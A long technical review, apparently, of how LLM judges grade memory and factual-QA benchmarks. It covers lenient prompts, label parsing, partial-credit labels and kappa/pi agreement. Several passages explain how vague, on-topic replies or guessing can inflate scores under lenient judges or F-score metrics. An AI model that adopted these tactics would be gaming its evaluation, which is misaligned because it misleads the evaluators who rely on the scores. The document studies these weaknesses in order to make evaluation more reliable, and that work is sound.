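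That average combines two very different kinds of answer. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but passed nearly two-thirds of the vague replies, which identified the topic and left out every specific detail. The post does not give the number of answers of each kind, but specific errors can make up no more than about 7% of the set, because about 11% of them passed, at most two-thirds of vague replies passed, and the overall pass rate was 62.81%. The overall rate is therefore essentially the pass rate for vague replies and should not be read as the chance that a wrong date passes.

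GPT-4o mini rejected most answers with a specific error, such as a wrong date, even though the topic rule, read literally, would accept them. It seems to reject answers that visibly conflict with the reference, although the prompt doesn't mention such conflicts.

A vague reply avoids that check because it gives the judge nothing to compare. Suppose a system answers the question about Caroline's visit with "Caroline went to the support group recently and found it powerful". The reply contains no date that could conflict with 7 May, and everything it says may be true. It is wrong only because it doesn't answer the question, which is a ground for rejection under the strict prompt but not the generous one.

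A weak memory system would also naturally produce such replies. Penfield Labs points out that a system can find the right conversation, extract nothing specific from it, and still earn credit. The pass rate of 62.81 is higher than the lenient scores of MemGAS, A-Mem and SeCom in the table above. Cui and colleagues used the same judge model on the same number of questions. If the two setups are otherwise equivalent, a system that named the topic but never gave a detail would have outranked all three.

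Penfield has a commercial interest in the subject because it develops a product that gives AI assistants persistent memory. It competes with systems that advertise LoCoMo scores and stands to gain if people trust the benchmark less. When criticizing a competitor's benchmark results, Penfield has disclosed that it works on a different memory project. It has also released its scripts, so others can check the numbers.

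Penfield Labs goes too far, though, when it argues that if a judge accepts 63% of intentionally wrong answers, score differences smaller than that can't be interpreted. The 63% is a pass rate for answers chosen to exploit the judge, not a margin of error. How much the judge's leniency distorts a comparison depends on how many vague answers each system gives. The seven systems in the table kept the same order under both judges, even though the largest difference between any two was 25 points.

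### Checking the verdicts on real answers

Measuring how often judges err on ordinary replies requires grading those replies again by a more trustworthy method, which for some questions can be a program. *MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of memory for long conversations that include images. Its judge is Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The judge's prompt is much stricter than the generous one. The judge must not accept "loosely related concepts" and, for questions about a single fact, must fail answers that are too vague.

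Seven of the benchmark's nine question types have answers in a fixed form, such as a whole number, a date or a choice between A and B. Ren and colleagues wrote a rule for each of these types and used the rules to regrade 12,234 answers from 34 systems. In the last two columns of the table, a verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the rule's. All figures except the number of answers are percentages.

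| Required answer | Answers | Judge's score | Rule's score | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A count | 1,551 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| A calculated amount | 1,440 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Yes or no | 1,082 | 47.3 | 42.2 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Events in order | 661 | 27.5 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| The longer of two durations | 2,632 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| A date | 2,285 | 53.0 | 47.3 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
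| A refusal to answer | 2,583 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| All | 12,234 | 42.3 | 37.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

The judge was strict about numbers and lenient about almost everything else. When a question asked for events in order, it gave credit for nearly correct sequences, which almost doubled the score. When the conversation didn't contain the answer, the right response was to decline, but the judge sometimes accepted a hedged reply as a refusal. These false acceptances were 5.7% of all answers to such questions, but 22% of the answers that the rule marked wrong. For counts and amounts, the corresponding share was under 2%.

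A fixed rule can also make mistakes, particularly when a correct answer sits inside a long explanation that the program can't parse. Some of the 5.4% may therefore be correct answers that the judge was right to accept. The judge probably still errs towards leniency, because a smaller human check also found far more false acceptances than false rejections.

In *LAZYMEM*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on LoCoMo. They compared two versions of their memory system with ten alternatives on 314 of the benchmark's questions, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Three experts then checked all 3,768 verdicts against the question, the reference, the reply and the full conversation, and the majority view became the final label.

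The experts changed 294 of the judge's verdicts, and 293 of those were false rejections. The published scores imply that the judge had accepted roughly 2,190 answers and rejected about 1,580, so the experts reversed nearly one in five rejections and only one acceptance. The corrections raised the systems' scores by 4 to 11 points.

Yu and colleagues describe three common causes of false rejections:

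- The judge treated harmless differences in wording as errors, as with "3" and "3 weddings", or "45 minutes" and "45 minutes each way".
- It failed to recognize that a relative expression such as "last week" referred to the reference date.
- It overlooked a correct answer because the reply went on to add a cautious remark, such as "no exact date is given".

The same experts checked 1,300 verdicts on LongMemEval, which has stricter instructions. Here the errors were rarer and nearly balanced, with 18 false rejections and 16 false acceptances.

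### Why the checks disagree

The three checks differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Planted answers | Fixed rules | Human check on LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-VL-235B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Prompt on vague answers | accepts them if on topic | rejects them | unknown |
| Answers | wrong by design | real, in a fixed form | real, in free prose |
| Standard for a correct answer | none: every answer is wrong | match with a rule | experts' majority view |
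| Main error found | false acceptance | false acceptance | false rejection |

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves. Penfield's set contains no correct answers, so it cannot show whether a judge rejects correct answers. A fixed rule is stricter than any language model, which makes a flexible judge look lenient by comparison. The judge looks strict when it is compared with experts who can see the whole conversation. If a system answers "last week", the experts can look up when the speaker said it and confirm the date. The judge usually isn't given the conversation date, so it may reject the same answer.

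Faulty reference answers may add to the false rejections. Yu and colleagues found errors in the reference answers to 19 of their 314 questions, but kept those questions when correcting the scores. Across 12 systems, these questions account for 228 verdicts. If the experts graded replies against the conversation rather than the reference answer, some of the 293 false rejections occurred because the judge followed a wrong reference. Yu and colleagues do not report how many.

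The kinds of answer differed too. Penfield wrote replies that sound relevant but say nothing definite. Yu and colleagues discouraged such replies by prompting the model to answer concisely and to say what is missing "instead of inventing facts". A model that follows this instruction gives the judge fewer vague replies to accept by mistake, but it also adds more of the cautious remarks that led this judge to reject correct answers.

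The judge model cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro made balanced errors on LongMemEval and one-sided errors on LoCoMo. The prompts might explain the difference, but Yu and colleagues say only that they used the official prompts for both benchmarks, and they don't print the one for LoCoMo. If it contained the topic rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the rule far less freely than GPT-4o mini did. A judge can also be more lenient than its prompt, as in *MEMLENS*, where the judge gave credit for partial matches despite instructions to be exact. Researchers therefore can't tell from the prompt alone how lenient a judge will be.

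The LoCoMo judge may also have accepted more wrong answers than the human check suggests. The experts overturned only one of its acceptances. On LongMemEval, they overturned 16 of about 980, and at that rate they would have overturned about 36 on LoCoMo. They saw the judge's decision while making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They may also have been more forgiving on LoCoMo because many of its questions don't specify how much detail an answer needs.

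### When leniency changes a ranking

Whether a lenient judge reorders systems depends on how evenly it distributes the extra credit. Let *s* be a system's score under a strict standard, as a fraction, and let *λ* be the share of its rejected answers that the lenient judge accepts. If the lenient judge never rejects an answer that meets the strict standard, the new score is:

lenient score = s + λ(1 − s)

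If *λ* is the same for two systems A and B, their lenient scores differ by (1 − λ)(s_A − s_B). The better system stays ahead as long as *λ* is below 1, but its lead shrinks. With *λ* at 0.4, a lead of five points becomes three. A smaller lead is easier to confuse with chance, so leniency makes good systems harder to tell apart even when it affects them equally.

If *λ* differs, the weaker system B overtakes A when its additional credit exceeds A's original lead:

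λ_B(1 − s_B) − λ_A(1 − s_A) > s_A − s_B

EdgeMem came fairly close to losing first place in this way. The lenient judge accepted 44.3% of CompassMem's rejected answers. If it had accepted 46.4%, the two systems would have tied.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, System A gets 60 right, and its 40 errors are all specific, such as wrong dates. System B gets only 50 right, but 40 of its 50 errors are vague replies on the right topic. If the judge accepts every correct answer, 11% of specific errors and 62.8% of vague replies, as in Penfield's test, the order reverses and System B scores higher.

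| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Credit for specific errors | 40 × 0.11 = 4.4 | 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 |
| Credit for vague replies | 0 | 40 × 0.628 = 25.1 |
| Lenient score | 64.4 | 76.2 |

System A's 10-point lead becomes a deficit of almost 12. B would still win with only 18 vague replies among its 50 errors. This could happen even if its developers didn't intend to exploit the judge and only asked the answering model for a helpful reply in full sentences.

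All seven systems in the *EdgeMem* comparison share an answering prompt that makes them write in a similar style, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. Their stable order is good evidence that leniency does limited harm under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about published tables of LoCoMo scores because, as Penfield Labs notes, each system in those tables uses its own answering prompt and sometimes a different answering model.

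In *MEMLENS*, where answer style varies, Ren and colleagues report that the judge and the fixed rules put the same systems in the top five. They conclude that leniency does not reorder the top of the leaderboard. However, three of the judge's top ten fall out of the top ten under the rules, and all three write long justifications. The rank correlation across all 34 systems is 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this difference may arise because the rules miss correct answers in long replies. But Ren and colleagues also found that their judge was too lenient with answers of one to three words, and they corrected the scores of six models for it.

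False rejections, like false acceptances, can reverse a ranking. In the LoCoMo comparison by Yu and colleagues, a system called NanoMemory, which trims the retrieved conversation before answering, scored 0.68, while a simpler method that passes on the 50 most relevant messages untrimmed scored 0.66. The judge had wrongly rejected 13 of NanoMemory's answers and 25 of the simpler method's. Correcting these errors raised NanoMemory's score to 0.72 and the simpler method's to 0.74. Yu and colleagues call the judge's bias consistent across systems, which is true of its direction but not its size. False rejections ranged from 4.1% to 11.5% of a system's answers. The correction also moved their own small model from a tie with NanoMemory to a three-point lead. They do not say whether the experts knew which system had written each answer.

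Lenient judging also puts systems that admit when they don't know at a disadvantage. Under EdgeMem's original answering prompt, the model must reply "Not mentioned in the conversation" if the retrieved evidence doesn't contain the answer. With that prompt, it declined to answer 28% of the 1,540 answerable questions. Cui and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score by about eight points even under the strict judge, because some of the refusals replaced answers that would have been correct. A lenient judge increases the loss, because even when the evidence is missing, a vague reply on the right topic would pass more than 60% of the time at Penfield's rate, while a refusal earns nothing.

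## Forcing a verdict of correct or wrong

On LoCoMo, a refusal and a wrong date both score zero because the judge has only two labels. The judge replies in text, so a script has to convert each reply into CORRECT or WRONG before the verdicts can be counted. The choice of labels and the conversion can each change a score by several points.

### From text to label

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, use a typical setup for LoCoMo, with the generous prompt and GPT-4o mini as the judge. It turns text into a label in four steps:

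1. The prompt specifies the form of the verdict. It asks for a one-sentence explanation that finishes with CORRECT or WRONG, and for the label in JSON, a text format with named fields, as in {"label": "WRONG"}.
2. The judge writes its reply one token at a time, up to a limit of 300 tokens.
3. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the judge picks each token. Fu and colleagues set it to 0, which means always taking the most probable token.
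4. A parser, usually a few lines of code, extracts the label from the reply.

Temperature 0 makes a judge's verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. If the judge gives CORRECT a probability of 55% and WRONG 45%, it writes CORRECT every time at temperature 0. It writes WRONG in about 40% of runs at temperature 0.5 and in 45% at temperature 1.

Some benchmark graders run at a temperature above zero, so grading the same replies twice can give slightly different scores. In Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, a public implementation of both benchmarks, the grader's default temperature is 0.5 for SimpleQA and 1.0 for SimpleQA Verified.

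### When the parser finds both words, or neither

The generous prompt includes a warning not to use both CORRECT and WRONG, because doing so "will break the evaluation script". The warning makes sense if the script searches the whole reply for a label. For example, a judge might write, "It would be CORRECT if it said 7 May, but it says 8 May, so it is WRONG." A parser that looks for CORRECT first would accept the answer. One that takes the last label would reject it, which matches the judge's conclusion, and one that requires exactly one label would find no valid verdict. The warning doesn't help with a reply like "this is not CORRECT", which contains only the label CORRECT but means that the answer is wrong.

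The wording of the labels can also cause errors. INCORRECT contains CORRECT, so a careless search for CORRECT matches both. SimpleQA's grader avoids this by using the letters A, B and C for correct, incorrect and not attempted. However, in their published prompt, Wei and colleagues ask for the words first and the letters only afterwards. If a judge replied with a word and the parser took the first capital A, B or C, it would read CORRECT and INCORRECT as C (not attempted) and NOT ATTEMPTED as A (correct).

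A JSON field is safer because the parser reads only that field, whatever the explanation contains. But the generous prompt asks for an explanation and then for "just" the label in JSON, so a judge that follows the first instruction may produce text that a strict JSON parser rejects. *HEAMS* gives its LoCoMo judge separate fields for the explanation and the label, and gives the model provider a schema, a formal description of the fields a reply must contain. For SimpleQA, Inspect Evals uses a schema-based scorer by default and keeps the original string matching as an option.

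The judge can also answer in free text if the label is easy to find. The default instructions in *model graded*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, tell the judge to reason first and then write "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I". Anyone who changes that format must also change the pattern used to extract the grade.

Because a model writes its output in order, an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first, though a later one can still help people check the judge. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) require a written justification with every verdict on a short answer. During development, they noticed that many models were giving valid synonyms that were missing from the reference lists.

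Sometimes the parser finds no label at all. The token limit may cut off a long explanation before the verdict, or the request may fail. Researchers then have to decide how to count the answer. Fu and colleagues treat failed requests and invalid LoCoMo labels as unresolved, not as incorrect answers, while *HEAMS* counts unavailable scores as unsuccessful. If the judge accepts *k* of *N* answers and *u* verdicts are unusable, the two conventions give:

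- counted as wrong: k ÷ N
- excluded: k ÷ (N − u)

Suppose the judge accepts 1,078 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answers and gives unusable verdicts on 31, or 2%. The score is 70.0% if those 31 answers count as wrong and 71.4% if the researchers exclude them. That 1.4-point difference is larger than EdgeMem's 0.85-point lead over CompassMem under the lenient judge.

Excluding answers is fair only if the excluded ones resemble the rest. Lelièvre and colleagues provide a check on this, though for replies from the models being tested, not from a judge. Their parser looks for the chosen letter in replies to multiple-choice questions. When it finds none, a language model reads the reply and tries to identify the letter. The table shows two models' scores on the 137 English questions. The last column is calculated from their counts.

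| Model | Unparsed replies excluded | Unparsed replies rescued | Unparsed replies counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95/103 = 92.2% | 129/137 = 94.2% | 95/137 = 69.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52/97 = 53.6% | 67/137 = 48.9% | 52/137 = 38.0% |

All 34 of Claude's unparsed replies were correct, compared with 15 of Qwen's 40. Excluding these replies made Claude look slightly worse than it was and Qwen look better. Counting them as wrong would have lowered Claude's score by 25 points because of formatting alone.

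An unusable verdict from a judge is easier to repair because the candidate answer can be graded again. At temperature 0, though, an identical request will probably produce the same unusable reply, so the second attempt needs a higher token limit or a simpler format.

### What two labels leave out

Even a perfect parser can't recover a distinction that the labels leave out. With only two labels, the judge has to mark a partly right answer or a refusal as either fully right or fully wrong.

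The LoCoMo prompt in *HEAMS* has a rule for both cases. A reply that contains at least one correct item from the reference is CORRECT, so "stout and light beers" passes when the reference is "stout, lager". Saying "I don't know" or the equivalent is WRONG if the reference gives a factual answer. The prompt also accepts dates up to 14 days apart, so "20 May 2023" passes as the date of Caroline's visit to the support group on 7 May. Stating these rules openly is better than leaving them to the judge, but the score is still the same for an exact date and one 13 days off, or for an honest refusal and a made-up answer.

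### A third label for declining to answer

SimpleQA's "not attempted" label separates models that decline to answer from models that answer wrongly. Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers. Wei and colleagues calculate:

- overall correct = c ÷ (c + i + n)
- correct given attempted = c ÷ (c + i)
- F-score = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the other two metrics, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Neither metric is enough by itself. For example, a model that answers only one question and gets it right scores 100% on correct given attempted.

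In September 2025, Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 nano, from OpenAI's cheapest tier, on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. The reported percentages correspond to 108 correct answers, 314 incorrect ones and 578 questions not attempted. The model was correct on 10.8% of all questions and 25.6% of the 422 it attempted. The F-score, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, is 15.2%.

The third label can change a ranking. In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and o1-mini 8.1%. But GPT-4o mini answered 90.5% incorrectly, compared with 63.4% for o1-mini, which declined to answer far more often. As a result, o1-mini had the higher F-score, 9.4 to 8.6.

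The F-score still rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a model gains by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. For most models the threshold is much lower. Answering a question that the model would otherwise skip adds 1 to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. With a probability *q* of being right, guessing therefore raises the expected score approximately when:

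q > F ÷ 2

GPT-5 nano would raise its F-score by guessing on questions it skipped if more than 7.6% of those guesses were right. If it guessed on all 578 skipped questions and got 10% right, its F-score would rise from 15.2% to 16.6%, while its wrong answers would increase from 314 to about 834.

A penalty for wrong answers closes this loophole. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for not attempting and −*p* for an incorrect answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the probability of being correct, *q*, exceeds *p* ÷ (1 + *p*), which is 90% when *p* is 9. Whoever chooses *p* has to judge how much harm a wrong answer would do.

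Some evaluators do not report wrong answers separately from unattempted ones. Epoch AI, a research group, runs the SimpleQA Verified benchmark of Haas and colleagues with its three-label grader but reports only the share of correct answers. Epoch AI also tells models in the prompt that there is no penalty for being wrong. This suits a test of what models know but does not show whether they would admit ignorance.

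### A third label for half-right answers

Other graders use the third label for partly correct answers. This label is harder to apply because the judge has to decide how much of an answer may be missing.

Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) tested such a judge in *A-TMA*, while developing a method to help memory systems distinguish current facts from outdated ones. Their judge, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, was not small. A human annotator graded 100 of the same answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, without seeing the judge's label or the name of the system. The judge and the annotator agreed on 80% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.699. Merging "partially correct" with "correct" raised agreement to 93% and kappa to 0.847.

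Both calculations used the same verdicts. Merging "correct" and "partially correct" removed 13 of the 20 disagreements. The disagreements were mostly about partial credit, especially for relative dates in LoCoMo and for answers that named the right thing but omitted a required qualifier. With three labels, agreement on the 50 LoCoMo answers was only 72%.

Merging labels can also hide the difference between a weak judge and a stronger one. *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human labels of "correct", "incomplete" or "incorrect" on 330 answers to questions about companies' climate reports. The last row of the table is a baseline, calculated from the human labels, for a judge that marks every answer correct.

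| Judge | Agreement with three labels | Agreement after merging "incomplete" with "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not shown the question | 165 (50%) | 272 (82%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shown the question | 179 (54%) | 280 (85%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the question | 227 (69%) | 277 (84%) |
| "Correct" every time | 174 (53%) | 237 (72%) |

On the merged labels, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did as well as Claude, a much more expensive commercial model. With all three labels, it fell 15 points behind Claude and barely beat the judge that labels every answer "correct". It could recognize incorrect answers but was poor at distinguishing complete answers from incomplete ones.

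Using only two labels doesn't remove this weakness if the benchmark requires complete answers, because incomplete answers then count as incorrect and every confusion between complete and incomplete is still an error. The small judge made 101 such errors (280 − 179), so its agreement on this stricter division can be at most 229 of 330, or 69%. Claude's published breakdown gives 258, or 78%. A high agreement figure for a small judge therefore means little unless one knows whether half-right answers were counted as correct or incorrect. Under LongMemEval's strict prompt, for instance, incomplete answers are marked wrong, so researchers who use it should validate how well their judge separates complete from incomplete answers.

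The same choice affects the score of the system being tested. Mankour and colleagues' best system answered 62% of the questions correctly and another 10% incompletely. With two labels, its score would be 72% if incomplete answers counted as correct and 62% if they counted as wrong.

### The case for two labels, and against

Using two labels makes the score easy to understand and the judge easier to validate. Sensitivity and specificity cover both kinds of error a two-label judge can make, while three labels allow six. The middle label may also be too rare to test well. In the climate study, people marked 63 of the 330 answers incomplete, and Claude gave the same label to 24 of them.

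A middle label also adds a second boundary to the one that binary labels have, and either can shift when researchers change the judge model or edit the prompt. If a new judge model labels more answers partially correct, scores change even though the answers are no better.

How researchers score partly correct answers can change how systems rank. In one *HEAMS* test, memory systems report what they have stored about a user, and a judge scores each requirement 0, 0.5 or 1. The replies are longer than typical short answers, but partial credit affects the totals in the same way. MilaMem beats HippoRAG by 82.0 to 80.8 with half credit, but trails it by 72.7 to 73.5 if a score of 0.5 counts as failure.

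However, judges can sometimes apply a third label reliably. Wei and colleagues read 100 replies from each of SimpleQA's three categories and disagreed with the grader on only two of the 300. This informal check suggests that people and judges can usually tell whether a reply attempts an answer, even if they disagree about how complete it is.

The main objection to using only two labels is that some answers can reasonably be graded either way, a problem known as rating indeterminacy. Suppose ten people grade "May 2023" as an answer to "When did Caroline go to the support group?", and all ten think either verdict is defensible. When they have to choose one, six mark it correct and four mark it wrong. The majority label is "correct", so a judge that outputs "wrong" appears mistaken, even though all ten raters would have accepted its verdict.

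These forced choices can make a comparison between judges misleading. A judge that happens to resolve ambiguous cases the way the raters did can show higher agreement than one that makes fewer real mistakes. One remedy is to let raters select every verdict they consider reasonable, and count a judge as wrong only when it chooses one they did not select. Another is to reword the question, as SimpleQA did, which also removes the ambiguity for the system being tested.

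### Keeping the judge's uncertainty

A judge that gives CORRECT a probability of 55% produces the same label at temperature 0 as one that gives it 99%. If the model provider reveals token probabilities, researchers can keep them and calculate a score between 0 and 1:

s = p(CORRECT) ÷ (p(CORRECT) + p(WRONG))

Suppose a judge gives four answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 of being correct. If it must label each one correct or wrong, it accepts three of the four, or 75%. The average of the probabilities is 53%, which is a better estimate of the share of correct answers only if the probabilities match reality, so that about 55% of answers given 0.55 are correct. Comparing the probabilities with human labels on a calibration set can test this.

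A model may split a label into several tokens, so the probabilities of single-letter labels are easier to compare than those of words. If the judge writes an explanation first, the label's probability also depends on that explanation. Once it has written "so the date is wrong", it will give WRONG a probability close to 1, however uncertain the verdict was at the start.

Averaging several votes avoids some of these problems. Researchers run the judge repeatedly at a temperature above 0 and record how often it accepts the answer. This doesn't require token probabilities, and each run can include a new explanation. But a few votes give only a rough estimate. Ten votes require ten calls to the judge, and if the true acceptance rate is 55%, the standard error is still about 16 percentage points.

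Some evidence suggests that repeating a question shows how uncertain a model is, although it comes from models answering questions rather than grading them. Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that the answers a model gave more often were more often correct. For judges, Haas and colleagues used disagreement between ten repeated verdicts to find unclear grading instructions. But repeating a verdict with one model won't catch a mistake it makes every time, which is one reason Lelièvre and colleagues take a majority vote of three judges from different providers.

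Neither method replaces a label for partly correct answers. A judge may give WRONG a probability of 99% for "Malia" because it names only one of Obama's two daughters. Another answer may get a score of 0.5 because the judge can't determine whether an unfamiliar nickname refers to the right person. Averaging these scores as partial credit would miscount both answers, since the first is half right and the second is either fully right or wrong.

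## Agreement between judges and human raters

Researchers usually check a judge's verdicts by having people grade a sample of the same answers and counting how often the judge agrees with them. Published agreement rates are typically above 90%, but a judge can reach 90% while marking most of the wrong answers correct if few of the answers are wrong.

### Percent agreement, kappa and pi

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, people mark 90 of the answers correct, and a judge grades the same answers.

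| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| People say wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Percent agreement, written p_o, is the share of answers on which the judge and the human rater give the same verdict. Here both accepted 88 of the 100 answers and both rejected 2, so p_o is 90%. But the judge rejected only two of the ten wrong answers, and a script that accepted every answer would also reach 90%.

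Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi deal with this by subtracting p_e, the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coefficients differ only in p_e. Let *h* be the share of answers that people accept, *j* the share that the judge accepts, and *m* the average of the two.

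- Cohen's kappa: p_e = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)
- Scott's pi: p_e = m² + (1 − m)²

In the example, *h* is 0.90, *j* is 0.96 and *m* is 0.93. Chance agreement is 0.868 for kappa and 0.870 for pi, which gives a kappa of 0.24 and a pi of 0.23. The 90% agreement makes the judge look much better than either coefficient does. If people had marked 50 answers correct and 50 wrong, and the judge had made five errors of each kind, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa and pi would both be 0.80.

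Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own acceptance rate, so it doesn't fully penalize a judge that accepts too many answers. Pi assumes that both raters share one rate. This makes its chance term larger by (h − j)² ÷ 2, where h and j are the human's and the judge's acceptance rates. Pi therefore never exceeds kappa, and the gap is tiny unless the two rates are far apart. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of *Judging the Judges* and switched to pi for this reason. One formula in their appendix is labeled pi but uses kappa's chance term, though the error makes little difference at the values they report for good judges.

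Both coefficients depend on the share of correct answers as well as on the judge. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are correct, but 0.59 when 90% of them are. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and the counts of false acceptances and false rejections are more useful than either coefficient.

### Thirteen judges on 400 trivia questions

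Thakur and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task, because when people agree almost perfectly about which answers are correct, a judge that disagrees with them is probably wrong. They asked nine models 400 questions drawn at random from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The models were Llama-2 in three sizes and Mistral 7B, each with and without chat training, and GPT-4 Turbo. Eleven language models then graded the answers, which were also scored by exact match and substring match.

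Three people graded 1,200 answers to set the human standard. On average, each person agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a pi of 0.96. This comparison slightly favors the people, because each person's vote counted toward the majority. In the main experiment, one person graded each answer.

The third column shows each judge's average score over the nine answering models. The human average was 69.8. The last column shows each judge's rank correlation with the human scores.

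| Judge | Scott's pi | Average score given | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 72.4 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 71.2 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 68.6 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 72.4 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 74.4 | 0.95 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.69 | 79.4 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 79.8 | 0.98 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 74.5 | 0.95 |
| Substring match | 0.64 | 55.0 | 0.99 |
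| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | 83.0 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.47 | 85.0 | 0.94 |
| Exact match | 0.47 | 40.6 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 71.8 | 0.71 |

Three judges came within about eight or nine points of the pi between human raters, and the rest were well behind. Percent agreement made these differences look smaller. Llama-3 8B, for example, had a pi of only 0.59 but agreed with people on well over 80% of answers. Some judges with more than 90% agreement gave scores that differed from the human scores by more than 10 points.

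Gemma 2B had by far the lowest pi, but its average score was only two points too high because it overrated some systems and underrated others. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to judge, did no better than the general-purpose Mistral 7B.

Thakur and colleagues report that the best judges' scores differ from human scores by up to 5 points, but their score table contains two larger gaps. Human raters gave the chat version of Llama-2 13B a score of 56.5, while Llama-3 70B gave it 64.0 and Llama-3.1 70B gave it 64.75. That system's answers were unusual in form (exact match accepted only one of 400), which may have made them harder to judge. GPT-4 Turbo stayed within 4.25 points of the human score for every system. It showed no sign of favoring its own answers here, scoring them 90.0 against the human raters' 91.5.

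### Which wrong answers get through

Thakur and colleagues sorted the errors in 900 Llama-2 7B outputs by hand to find out what the judges missed. The table shows how often the judges correctly rejected each kind of wrong answer.

| Kind of wrong answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong person, place or thing | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Underspecified | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Too few items in a list | 80.0% | 60.0% |
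| Too many items in a list | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Other, including "I do not know" | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Both judges almost always rejected answers with a wrong name, but they accepted most answers that were correct but incomplete. The last row is based on at most 11 answers, too few to conclude much. The published shares add up to 131%, so it is unclear how common each kind of answer was.

The low figures for underspecified answers may overstate the judges' weakness. The human graders were explicitly told to reject such answers, but under the main judge prompt, as printed in the paper, the judge only has to decide whether the response is correct "based on the references provided". A judge that accepts "December" for "December 20" under that prompt has applied a looser standard than the human graders, rather than misread the answer. The score is equally wrong either way for someone who wants the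 strict standard.

However, stating the rule did not reliably improve agreement. Thakur and colleagues compared two short prompts, of about 45 and 58 tokens, with two that gave detailed guidelines, of 245 and 301 tokens. As the prompts grew, the three best judges agreed with people slightly more often, while the weaker judges agreed less often. Their explanation is that weaker models cannot follow many instructions at once.

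The longer prompts also contain contradictory instructions, which could produce the same result. The 245-token version tells the judge to evaluate "True" or "False", then to output only "correct" or "incorrect". The 301-token version also requires one of those last two labels, but then allows "maybe correct" when the judge is unsure. Weak models may fail to infer the intended output from such instructions, even though strong models can. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of length and contradiction. Anyone giving a small judge detailed matching rules should test the longer prompt against a short one.

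### Control answers

Some of a judge's errors can be detected without human labels. Thakur and colleagues gave judges four made-up answers to every question: an exact copy of one of the references, the word "Yes", the word "Sure", and the question itself. A competent judge should accept the first and reject the other three.

Judges generally rejected answers that just repeated the question. Several accepted "Yes" and "Sure" surprisingly often, especially Llama-2 70B, which agreed reasonably well with people on real answers. Some judges rejected exact copies of the reference. Thakur and colleagues suspect that when an answer is unrelated to the question, the judge grades a reference instead, but they did not test this.

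A benchmark designer can run these controls with a few hundred judge calls. Failing them is a good reason to choose another judge, but passing them is only weak evidence that a judge is good, because real systems seldom answer a factual question with "Sure".

### Why poor judges can still rank systems

A judge that misrates every system by a similar amount still ranks them correctly. Substring match underrated every system by 10 to 22 points, yet its ranking matched the human one except that two adjacent systems were swapped. Mistral 7B overrated every system by 5 to 18 points and ranked them as well as GPT-4 Turbo did.

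Ranking was easier because human scores ranged widely, from 56 to 91.5, and most pairs of systems were more than nine points apart. The researchers had also told the chat models to answer in a few words, which suits substring matching. When Kamalloo and colleagues compared systems that wrote in very different styles, string matching ranked them differently than human raters did. Seven of the nine systems scored within two points of another, and a high rank correlation is weak evidence about such close pairs, because swapping two neighbors in a ranking of nine lowers it by less than 0.02. As a judge, Mistral 7B ranked the chat version of Llama-2 13B above the base version of Llama-2 7B, although human raters scored the chat version six points lower. Memory systems can score within a point or two of each other on LoCoMo, and the trivia experiment doesn't show that such a judge would rank them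 correctly.

### A model of leniency

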